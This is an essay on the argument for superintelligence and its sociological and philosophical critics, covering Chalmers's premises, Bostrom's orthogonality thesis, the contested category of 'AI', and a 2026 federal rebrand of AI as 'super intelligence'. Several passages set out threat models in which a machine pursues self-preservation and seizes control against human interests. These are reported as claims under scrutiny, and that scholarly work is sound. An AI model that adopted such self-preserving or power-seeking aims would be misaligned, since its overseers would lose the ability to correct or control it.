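# Machine intelligence as a social and cultural construction, and the critique of superintelligence claims

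## What superintelligence means, and what it means to call it a construction

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people may one day build such a machine, and some of them expect it to transform human life or end it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term, usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Scholars in sociology, philosophy, anthropology and media studies have criticised this way of talking about machines. Some hold that "intelligence" is too loose a label to support forecasts. Others point to the human labour and writing behind what machines do, or compare the expectation of superintelligence with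 myth and religion. Many call AI a "social construction", meaning that AI, or our idea of it, exists as it does because of human choices, interests and conventions.

Beliefs about superintelligence can be true even if they have social causes, though it is easy to assume otherwise. To judge what the critics have shown, one needs to set out each part of the argument they attack and understand how a claim of social construction can affect it.

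### The argument for superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's opinion of 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would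 leave human ability far behind. Writers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement.

Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, although it is part of the same sentence, as an extract on the e-book service Bookmate shows.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose steps an opponent can deny individually. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there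 is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision not to go ahead, or an enforced law against it. Chalmers deliberately keeps the term narrow, because if it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly empty.

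The timings are also generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers lists bolder forecasts: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 of a singularity by 2021 (an estimate Yudkowsky later dropped), the novelist Vernor Vinge named the years between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but that it was more likely than not before 2100. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates passed without the events they predicted. That ought to make people warier of new dates, but the three steps do not depend on the timing of those forecasts.

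Chalmers offers two arguments for the first step, from people to AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as people do. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster. Opponents of both arguments include Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who denied that any computer could emulate human thought, and John Searle, who argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that the artificial system need not be the kind of computer they had in mind. He answers Searle by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour only. A system whose outputs look superintelligent will change the world whether or not it understands anything.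 This stipulation matters because several of the critics care about understanding, or about who deserves the credit, and it excludes both questions from the argument.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on the fact that engineers can usually improve a method once it works, for instance with a better learning algorithm or longer training. Chalmers grants that some methods are exceptions, such as brain emulation, since emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent.

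The last step is Good's explosion. Chalmers identifies its most important assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is at least δ times as able as the one that built it, with δ greater than 1. After *n* generations, ability has grown by a factor of at least δ to the power *n*, and a hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations. At 10 per cent a generation that is 49 generations, which need not take long if the designers run on fast hardware. But if the gains shrink, in Chalmers's own example from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow. To know whether to expect an explosion or this modest improvement, we need evidence about how far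 AI speeds up AI research, which no analysis of the word "intelligence" can supply. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious structural obstacle, though less likely to stop the process than a decision by people or machines not to continue it.

Chalmers also anticipated the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence, and restated the argument without that concept. The new version starts with a capacity G, such as programming ability, where systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. It then assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings at least a small increase in H, another capacity that people care about, such as skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, then absent defeaters G will explode and H will rise with it. The argument now depends on which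 capacities are correlated, which Chalmers calls a substantive and open question. For example, one might expect scientific ability, but not happiness, to rise with programming ability.

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous is a further step, and it owes most to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject its standard definition, quoted by Wikipedia, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field that matters. Bostrom's argument requires such an intellect to be powerful, and he supports this by comparison with our own species. In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Applying this to machines is an analogy. Human beings conquered the planet in large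 groups, over a long time, with institutions and inherited knowledge, and the analogy will not much persuade someone who thinks those factors explain human dominance.

Bostrom's argument then needs a claim about goals, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. Bostrom imagines machines whose only ultimate aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to compute digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He accepts that a machine that did not see such a life as pointless might fail to be *reasonable* in some richer sense, but argues that it could still be extremely good at achieving its goal. There are a few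 exceptions, which the book repeats. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that these exceptions do not undermine the main point. If a superintelligent machine could have nearly any goal, it could do things deeply opposed to human interests.

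Bostrom adds that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, because it is more likely to achieve its goals if it continues to exist and those goals stay the same. The orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. It implies that a machine could have the wrong goal, which is a much weaker claim than that it will have one. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not show how easy it would be in practice to give a machine a chosen goal.

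Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes them as saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence by anything like current methods, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their main reason is that engineers grow today's systems through training instead of building them part by part, which makes loss of control the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

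With the assumptions that its defenders mention only in passing written in, the whole argument has six premises:

1. *Comparison.* Intelligence, or some set of capacities that matters, comes in degrees that one can compare between people and machines.
2. *Equivalence.* People will build machines at least as intelligent as themselves.
3. *Extension.* Soon afterwards there will be machines more intelligent than any person.
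4. *Amplification.* Those machines will design better ones, and the sequence will reach superintelligence.
5. *Power.* A superintelligent machine could do much to settle what happens on Earth.
6. *Goals.* Such a machine could have almost any final goal, including goals at odds with human interests.

Absent defeaters, then, there will be superintelligence, and it may be a catastrophe. The premises about comparison, equivalence, extension and amplification imply that superintelligence will arrive, but not that it will be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what goals a machine will have, which requires more than the list's premise about what goals it could have.

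### What a claim of social construction amounts to

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought the phrase "social construction" obscure and overused. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) asks what is supposed to be constructed, because people who argue about construction often have different things in mind. Sometimes they mean an object, which for Hacking is anything in the world, from rocks and quarks to evictions. Sometimes they mean an idea, such as a concept, a theory or a way of classifying. Hacking's main case is a study of the construction of "women refugees" in Canada. The study is about the woman refugee as a kind of person, a classification that lawyers, officials, social workers and activists had put together and that could have been different. It didn't need to show that social events produce refugees, since everyone knows that wars and governments drive women from their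 homes.

Something can be constructed and still be real. Hacking's example is rent, which would not exist without landlords, tenants and the practices that bind them. People made this institution and might have made a different one, but a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month still has to pay it, and people who fail to pay get evicted.

Rent is both real and constructed, but it does not follow that everything is. In 1996, during a public quarrel over the sociology of science, the literary theorist Stanley Fish argued that strikes in baseball are socially constructed and real, so physicists should not mind hearing the same about quarks. Hacking thought the comparison harmed Fish's own side, because there would be no strikes without the rules of baseball, whereas quarks, if they exist, were around long before there were rules of any kind. It is a different and interesting claim that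 physicists constructed the *idea* of the quark, and one may argue about whether a successful physics could have done without it.

Superintelligence is partly like a strike in baseball and partly like a quark. Whether a machine counts as "intelligent" may depend on a convention, as a strike does. But once someone has defined "better", whether the machine can design a better chip than its makers can does not depend on convention. The argument for superintelligence needs only facts of this second kind, though it needs a great many of them. Computers are constructions in the sense that people build them, so calling them constructions tells us little. Hacking observes that talk of social construction has a point only where people take something for granted and it seems inevitable, which is why nobody writes books to reveal that money is socially constructed. Where something does seem inevitable,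 the constructionist argues that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many also say that it is bad as it is, and some that we would be better off without it. A writer may stop at any of these points, as a historian does who shows how an idea came together without judging its merits.

So the useful targets for a constructionist about AI are ideas that people no longer question, such as the idea that the systems sold as AI form one natural kind, or that superintelligence will come whatever anyone decides. Chalmers does not hold the second idea, because his condition "absent defeaters" allows for people deciding against superintelligence.

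Hacking's other distinction, which follows the sociologist Karl Mannheim, is between refuting an idea and unmasking it. Refuting an idea means showing that it is false, while unmasking it means showing what purpose it serves, apart from whether it is true, in the hope that it will lose its hold on people. In an earlier essay, *Taking Bad Arguments Seriously*, Hacking found that nearly all the constructionist books on a long list aimed at unmasking. Two books by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie show how differently such work can turn out. MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles showed that the accepted measures of accuracy had developed to suit the people who paid for missiles and built them, which discredited the claim that these measures were simply correct. MacKenzie's study of British statistics traced standard methods to the class interests of Victorian and Edwardian England and to its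 enthusiasm for eugenics, the programme of breeding better human beings. That history did not discredit the correlation coefficient, which statisticians still rightly use every day.

MacKenzie found that interests played a part in both histories. He discredited the missile measures by also examining what they measured, but the statistical methods remained credible because their origins had no bearing on whether they worked. The genetic fallacy is to treat a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. A critic who shows that hopes for superintelligence come from science fiction, or from a company's need for investors, still has to say which of MacKenzie's two cases this one resembles.

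### How sociologists came to study AI

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar studied laboratories before turning to AI. With the French sociologist Bruno Latour, Woolgar had written *Laboratory Life*, a book on how scientists construct facts and one of Hacking's leading examples. In the 1980s the excitement in AI was over expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of specialists. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, Woolgar (1985) surveyed discussion of these programs and found a marked rhetoric of progress and a narrow notion of what sociologists were competent to discuss. Woolgar asked why sociologists should study only the people who made the machines and not the machines themselves. Excluding the machines presumes a distinction between human behaviour and what machines do, and Woolgar wanted to examine that presumption.

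Later sociologists took this in different directions. Harry Collins, in slides for a 2016 lecture, drew on studies of how scientists reach agreement to argue that computers will not mimic human performance until people can embed them in social life. He calls for a social constructivism of principle to support this work, but his conclusion is a forecast about machines that could turn out to be wrong. The constructionist tradition has no agreed position on whether machines act. Lindgren and Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, propose that researchers treat technological and human actors as social actors on equal terms, which other critics of AI would regard as the mistake they are trying to correct.

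### Six critiques, and the premises they bear on

The critics of superintelligence make at least six different complaints, and a reply to one is often no reply to another.

The complaint that the category is a convention challenges the comparison premise. Researchers took the name "artificial intelligence" from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and if it covers techniques with little in common, "more of it" may mean nothing definite. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained after hearing Chalmers speak that the talk never defined AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but by distances (as far above us as we are above a mouse) that presuppose the scale the critics doubt. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reviewer for Reason similarly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling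 their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. Chalmers's version with G and H is the best answer available. It gives up the single scale, but anyone using it must show, capacity by capacity, that the ones people care about rise together.

Another group of critics holds that the ability belongs to people. On this view, a system trained on human writing is a cultural technology, a tool like print or a library that lets people use knowledge gathered by others. As a claim about who deserves credit, this does not challenge any of Chalmers's premises, because he counts only outputs. If a critic adds that a machine that draws on the human record cannot get far beyond it, the argument does bear on the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, but this added claim is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

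The complaint about agency is that people describe machines as wanting and deciding when they do neither. It bears on the goals premise, and on the power premise to the extent that power requires something that acts. Proponents are less naive about this than their critics sometimes suggest. Chalmers concedes that talk of a machine's values may be "a sort of anthropomorphism" but keeps it as a working assumption. Bostrom opens the 2012 paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines, and cites the early chatbot ELIZA as a very dumb system to which people might ascribe intelligence. Bostrom is also uneasy with the word "drive" for a machine's intermediate goals, since most of us fill out tax returns without feeling a drive to do so. Bostrom's argument does, however, require that predictions based on goals come out right. If a machine reliably steers events towards some result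 and works around obstacles, the danger is the same whether or not it "really" wants anything. To defeat the goals premise, a critic has to show that such predictions fail.

The other three complaints do not directly challenge any premise. Some critics call superintelligence a myth, by which scholars usually mean a shared story, true or false, that gives a technology its meaning. Some say that belief in it resembles a religion, a comparison supported by Good's 1965 prediction that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Some say that talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, serves the companies that build AI. All three complaints could accurately describe the believers even if every premise on the list were true.

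They can still matter indirectly, through testimony. Most people cannot assess the amplification premise and rely on what AI researchers and executives tell them. If those sources have money at stake, or belong to a community that rewards belief, their word should count for less, just as a court gives less weight to a witness who stands to inherit. But discounting their testimony is not evidence against the premise, and some of the argument does not rely on testimony. For example, the strength of Chalmers's point that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight does not depend on who repeats it or what they stand to gain.

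## Whether artificial intelligence names a real kind of thing

Some critics object to the comparison premise because they think "artificial intelligence" refers to nothing in particular. Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, makes this case at length in *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an Oxford encyclopedia of science, technology and society. Unusually for an encyclopedia entry, it doesn't define its subject, because Bender thinks the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It instead describes what people have used the *idea* of AI to do.

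### A name for a grant proposal

John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 in a proposal written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten men the following summer. The topics included programming languages, the complexity of calculations, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Bender argues that they needed a label for this assortment that would appeal to the funder and set them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy later admitted part of this, explaining in 1973 that the name dated from when "we were trying to get money for a summer study in 1956" (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*).

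The proposal rested on the "conjecture" that people could describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that by calling this a conjecture, the four men excused themselves from defending it or defining its terms, then carried on as though it were true. That description is fair, but researchers often begin with a conjecture and find out later whether it was any good.

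The conjecture has had a mixed history. Nobody wrote down a precise description of how people translate a sentence or recognise a face. Instead, engineers precisely described a learning procedure and ran it on enormous amounts of data. The resulting systems can do both tasks, but engineers cannot describe their inner workings in nearly as much detail as the learning procedure. This supports at most the part of the conjecture about learning, and only for one way of learning.

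It also matters little that the term "artificial intelligence" was coined in a funding proposal. Scientists often name a field with a funder in mind, and some of those fields turn out to study something real.

Bender's better evidence is the range of things now called "AI". People use the term for systems that calculate the likely shape of a protein, choose moves in chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face, and generate text and images. They also use it for programs that purport to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Bender writes that these are separate systems. Some share components, but "they are all purpose-built". A single technology that did all this would look like something that learns as flexibly as a person.

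Calling different programs "artificial intelligence" can help sell them. A buyer who has been talking to a fluent chatbot may be more inclined to trust a program marketed as able to read character from faces, although the chatbot's fluency is no evidence that the other program works. Bender thinks salespeople rely on this.

AI's methods have varied as much as its products. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a special issue of a history of science journal, compares the main approaches since the 1950s. Early programs modelled reasoning as the manipulation of symbols, expert systems stored human knowledge as "if–then" rules, and machine learning finds patterns in large bodies of data. The paper finds that these approaches appear to have very little in common, but that they share an underlying unity in the managerial, military and industrial purposes they served. Those shared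 purposes may be a good reason to write one history of AI, but they are little help in predicting what the next system will be able to do.

Definitions meant to cover all of AI tend to rely on a comparison with people, and Bender asks which one. Defining AI as a system that does something only people could do before would once have included the pocket calculator, while requiring it to do everything people can do would exclude every system built so far.

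### Intelligence as a ranking of people

The comparison with people brings in the word "intelligence", which Bender calls an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. The authority for this is Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist whose 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* followed attempts to measure minds from the skull collections of the nineteenth century to the intelligence tests of the twentieth. The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first practical test in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and warned against treating the result as a fixed quantity. Psychologists in the United States ignored the warning. They took the score as a measure of inborn ability and used it to rank races and nationalities. Gould blamed two habits of thought: turning an abstraction into a thing inside the head, and arranging people along a single line. (Whether a general factor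 explains test scores is a statistical question, which a later section takes up.)

*The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), by the philosopher Stephen Cave, describes how men justified their rule over women, and colonisers their rule over the colonised, by claiming to be more intelligent. Cave suspects that this legacy also shapes fears about AI, because people who have grown up with the idea that the more intelligent are entitled to rule will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to rule them.

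That may well explain why some people find the power premise easy to believe. It doesn't test the premise, since one can deny that intelligence *entitles* anybody to rule and still think a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion would be *able* to. The history weakens the comparison premise more, because Chalmers's definitions rely on a single scale of human intelligence. Gould and Cave describe how that scale came to seem natural, and how often the people who drew it up put themselves at the top.

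### Critics who treat AI as one thing

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied computing since the 1980s, applied this kind of criticism to the critics themselves. In *The Uncontroversial "Thingness" of AI* (2023), Suchman asked how AI had come to look like a thing when people disagree about everything else to do with it. People who argue over whether AI is biased, dangerous or overrated all take for granted that there is such a thing. Critics who attack AI in general may therefore help to sustain the category and the investment it attracts. Suchman did not deny that techniques using large amounts of data and computing power exist and are spreading, but recommended describing particular ones, with their locations and effects.

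Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make a similar argument about street protest. They sympathise with much of the protesters' anger, but argue that protest against "AI" makes many products, companies and decisions look like a single agent with a will of its own, which is how some of the companies would like people to see it. They photographed graffiti in Montréal, where activists had also vandalised Mila, an AI research institute, and written "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Placards at demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

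Luccioni and LaCroix distinguish three ways in which the term "artificial intelligence" is indeterminate. *Referential* indeterminacy means that speakers slide between a technique, a model, an application, a data centre and an imagined future machine without noticing. *Conceptual* indeterminacy means that nobody has agreed conditions for counting as AI. *Ontological* indeterminacy means that there may be no single technological kind for the term to name. They concede that none of these entails the others. People used the word "gold" loosely for centuries and could not have said what made something gold, but gold was still a real kind of thing.

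Their most persuasive example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a 2026 interview that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and tracking biodiversity are mostly small and predictive. The large language models that drive the building of data centres need orders of magnitude more energy and have so far been of little use for this work. Calling both "AI" can make the benefits of the small programs seem to justify the energy used by the large models.

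Legislators can regulate things that don't form a unified class, so Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they write that, if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". They have evidence that definitions differ. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human intellect, while the European Union and the United States define it by its autonomy and its power to make predictions and decisions. But poisons, weapons and vehicles are not unified classes either, and legislators regulate all three. A bicycle and a lorry have little in common mechanically, so legislators attach different duties to each. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend much the same approach when they praise statutes aimed at particular applications, such as automated hiring. Some of the protesters are also more precise than Luccioni and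 LaCroix allow, such as those who object to a particular data centre and its gas turbines at the end of their road.

### Naming by decree

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported for Axios that Trump had been asking followers on social media to vote on a new name, amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. Walker could not establish whether Trump had the existing meaning of "superintelligence" in mind, and the White House did not immediately respond to the question. Merchant thought he did not, and guessed that Trump meant "super" as in Superman.

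A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains its terms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Federal departments must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, reports and websites, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The order defines SI as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set. A spam filter arguably fits that description. If so, the executive branch's official term for it has been "super intelligence" since 29 September, though only the name has changed.

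*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. That deadline passed in late November, but on 6 December *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek, still gave the old definition.

Officials have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that the State Department calls one of its programmes its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. When the Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, whether AI might be involved.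 Mullin, possibly joking, replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would say "SI" only for a large language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

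Some commentators think the new name repeats an old trick. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) reported that technology executives had joined the rebranding effort. Merchant compared the effort with McCarthy's search for summer funding. In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) objected that shared language already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little.

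The episode supports part of the constructionist case, because a president can give a grand name to a mix of software and have departments repeat it. But naming has limits, and Lieu's reply makes sense only if there is some standard that systems meet or fail to meet regardless of what officials call them. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, a term that in the executive branch's new vocabulary covers spam filters.

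### One model for many of the tasks

Bender's statement that the systems are "all purpose-built" is true of those the article cites. The protein program cannot play Go, and the Go program cannot translate. The statement is much less true of the models most people now mean by AI. A single model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, can translate a letter, answer questions about a photograph, suggest a chess move, recommend a book and write a computer program, which covers a good part of Bender's list. Predicting the shape of a protein is still mostly a job for specialised software, though a general model can operate that software.

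Bender could reply that a language model is still a specialist. The article separates three things that researchers mean by "generalisation". A system may work on data it has not seen before. An algorithm may apply to many kinds of data, while each system trained with it stays specialised. Or a system may learn as flexibly as people do, an ambition Bender considers harmful to the science. On this view, a language model's one task is to model which words tend to follow which, and people read the other skills into its output.

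This is roughly right as an account of how the models begin their training, but it does not restore the claim about purpose-built systems. If one system specialized in text produces both a usable translation and a working program, it is doing two of the jobs on the list, however it was trained. Bender can still make the separate objection that it understands neither the letter nor the program.

The journalist Garrison Lovely defends the term in *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *Obsolete*. Lovely thinks "AI" has become a coherent subject in a way it was not before about 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Since then one approach, deep learning, has driven progress in nearly every area. Engineers adjust the connections in a large artificial neural network, example by example, until its results improve,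 and the same ingredients (data, computing power and better algorithms) have helped everywhere. Lovely concedes that companies put the label on software that hardly deserves it. Lovely also considers "artificial general intelligence" so widely misused that the excerpt replaces it with "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that could do people's jobs from end to end.

Luccioni and LaCroix complain that what is true of one system called AI may not be true of another. Their complaint supplies a reasonable test of how far a shared method makes a kind. A category is real, in the sense that matters for forecasting, to the extent that findings about some of its members hold for the rest. Chemists can test one sample of gold and predict how the next will behave, but nobody can do the same for the category of things that weigh more than a kilogram.

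By this test, "AI" in the broad sense does badly. Very little that anyone learns about a protein program will carry over to a system that recommends films, and still less to an expert system from 1985. Large deep learning models do better. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls predictably as its developers add computing power. Lovely quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of this result, that halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. This means the error falls roughly as the twentieth root of computing power. Lovely estimates that computing power for leading models grows 4.5 times a year, so a millionfold increase would take about nine years. The improvement is slow but regular, and no one has found a similar regularity across everything sold as AI.

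The label "artificial intelligence" covers a loose collection of technologies, including a smaller group that is fairly closely related. Bender is right that the whole collection is loose, and the warning about borrowed credibility stands. But the argument for superintelligence is about the smaller group, or whatever succeeds it, so it would be no weaker if people stopped calling film recommendations AI.

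### Claims that do without the word

Even if the critics persuaded people to stop using the word "intelligence" for machines, someone could still say that a certain system outperforms people at certain tasks, because that claim needs no definition of intelligence. Lovely proposes setting aside the argument about true "thinking" and asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. Alan Turing did the same in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation.

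METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a measure of this kind. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model fails half the time. According to Lovely, the best model managed tasks of about 50 minutes in March 2025 and just under 12 hours in February 2026. Those figures can be disputed, but they don't depend on a definition of intelligence.

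People have disputed these measurements usefully without having to settle whether the tools are intelligent. METR asked the maintainers of real software projects to judge programming solutions that had passed automatic tests, and they rejected half. After adjusting for this, its researchers cut one model's time horizon from 50 minutes to about eight. In another METR experiment, experienced programmers with access to the AI tools of early 2025 felt about 20 per cent more productive but got 19 per cent less done. Luccioni and LaCroix cite that result as a sign that the promised gains have yet to appear, but they leave out the follow-up, which Lovely reports. When METR tried to repeat the study later that year, many programmers were unwilling to work without the tools, and those who returned from the first group were nearly 20 per cent faster with them.

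Critics of testing know the weakness in this reply, which is that a task is usually a stand-in for something else. Turing chose conversation because it looked like a good stand-in for thought in 1950, but ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, showed how little it takes to keep a conversation going. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a chain of stand-ins in human testing, where a test question stands in for a skill and the skill for a supposed general capacity, with room for error at each link. Bender similarly objects that claims about an AI model's "capabilities" extrapolate from a finite set of test items. The statement about tasks is therefore secure only if it is limited to the tasks tested.

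"Virtually all cognitive domains" includes many tasks on which no one has tested AI systems, so a forecast of superintelligence depends on carrying results over from the tasks that have been tested. METR examined how well results carry over in a follow-up on nine further benchmarks, including mathematics, driving and computer use. It found the same exponential growth in every one, but at very different levels. When models could handle an hour or more of programming, they struggled with more than a few minutes of computer use.

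All of these were tasks that a computer can score. Lovely warns that AI tends to become very good at such tasks, so the sample makes it look more capable than it is overall. In November 2026, METR went some way beyond this sample, reporting that public models could complete new and harder tasks of up to 27 hours and were also improving at work that is hard to score.

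## The view that machine ability belongs to the people and culture behind it

Some critics accept that a program can translate a letter well, and do not much mind whether anyone calls it intelligent. They question whose ability the translation shows, since people wrote the texts the program learned from, other people corrected its answers, and the user tidies up the result. Much of this argument concerns credit and pay, and could be right whatever machines go on to do. But most of these critics also make the testable claim that a machine so dependent on people cannot do without them or get far beyond them.

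### The translators behind the program

The computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier made this argument using the example of automatic translation. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on the science website Edge, Lanier (2014) recalled that researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages from their dictionaries. Lanier thinks this was reasonable to try, because Noam Chomsky's work had suggested that language might have a small and elegant core, but nobody could make it work. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by gathering a huge number of real translations and having a program match the phrases of a new document with phrases that people had already translated. The results were clumsy but usable, and Lanier was delighted with them.

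Lanier objected to companies giving such services names and personalities, as with Siri and Cortana. In his view, this presents each service as a freestanding creature, when behind it are "literally millions of human translators". Because news and slang change daily, the companies collect new examples of translation every day from these people, who do not know about it and receive nothing for it.

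People often compare workers who lose out to a new technology with the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once there were cars. Lanier thinks translators are the opposite case, because their pay falls while the service still needs their work. Nor does he accept that free online services are payment enough. A musician who lives on informal benefits has to play every day and gets nothing when ill, which is why people invented employment, savings and property. (Lanier also compares the owners of the computers to a priesthood that has people build pyramids for a god.)

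Lanier's view implies that a translation program should deteriorate when its supply of fresh translations stops, which has turned out to be only partly true. Large language models translate well after learning mostly from ordinary text, so they depend less on translators in particular and more on everyone who writes. They also don't need new text every day. Collins (2024) points out in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that the training data for the early versions of ChatGPT ended in 2021. ChatGPT still translated competently in 2023, though it could not have learned any newer slang from that data. Lanier was right about where the ability came from but overestimated how often the program needs new examples. The case for paying people still holds, since the companies did not pay for the old examples either.

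### The argument on Edge

Lanier also thought that the focus on AI misdirects people's fears. If someone works out how to print cheap assassination drones, teenagers or terrorists might send them out to kill people, or an AI program might. Lanier said it hardly matters which, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to find a way to control it.

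The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, disagreed. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compares Lanier's claim to saying that human beings rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier's point holds for a program that can do only what a teenager could do, but it is less convincing for one that is much better than people at finding actuators that nobody thought to guard. Arguing against another contributor, MIRI gave the example of trading software that needed only access to a stock exchange, and no drones, to nearly bankrupt the firm Knight Capital before anyone could react.

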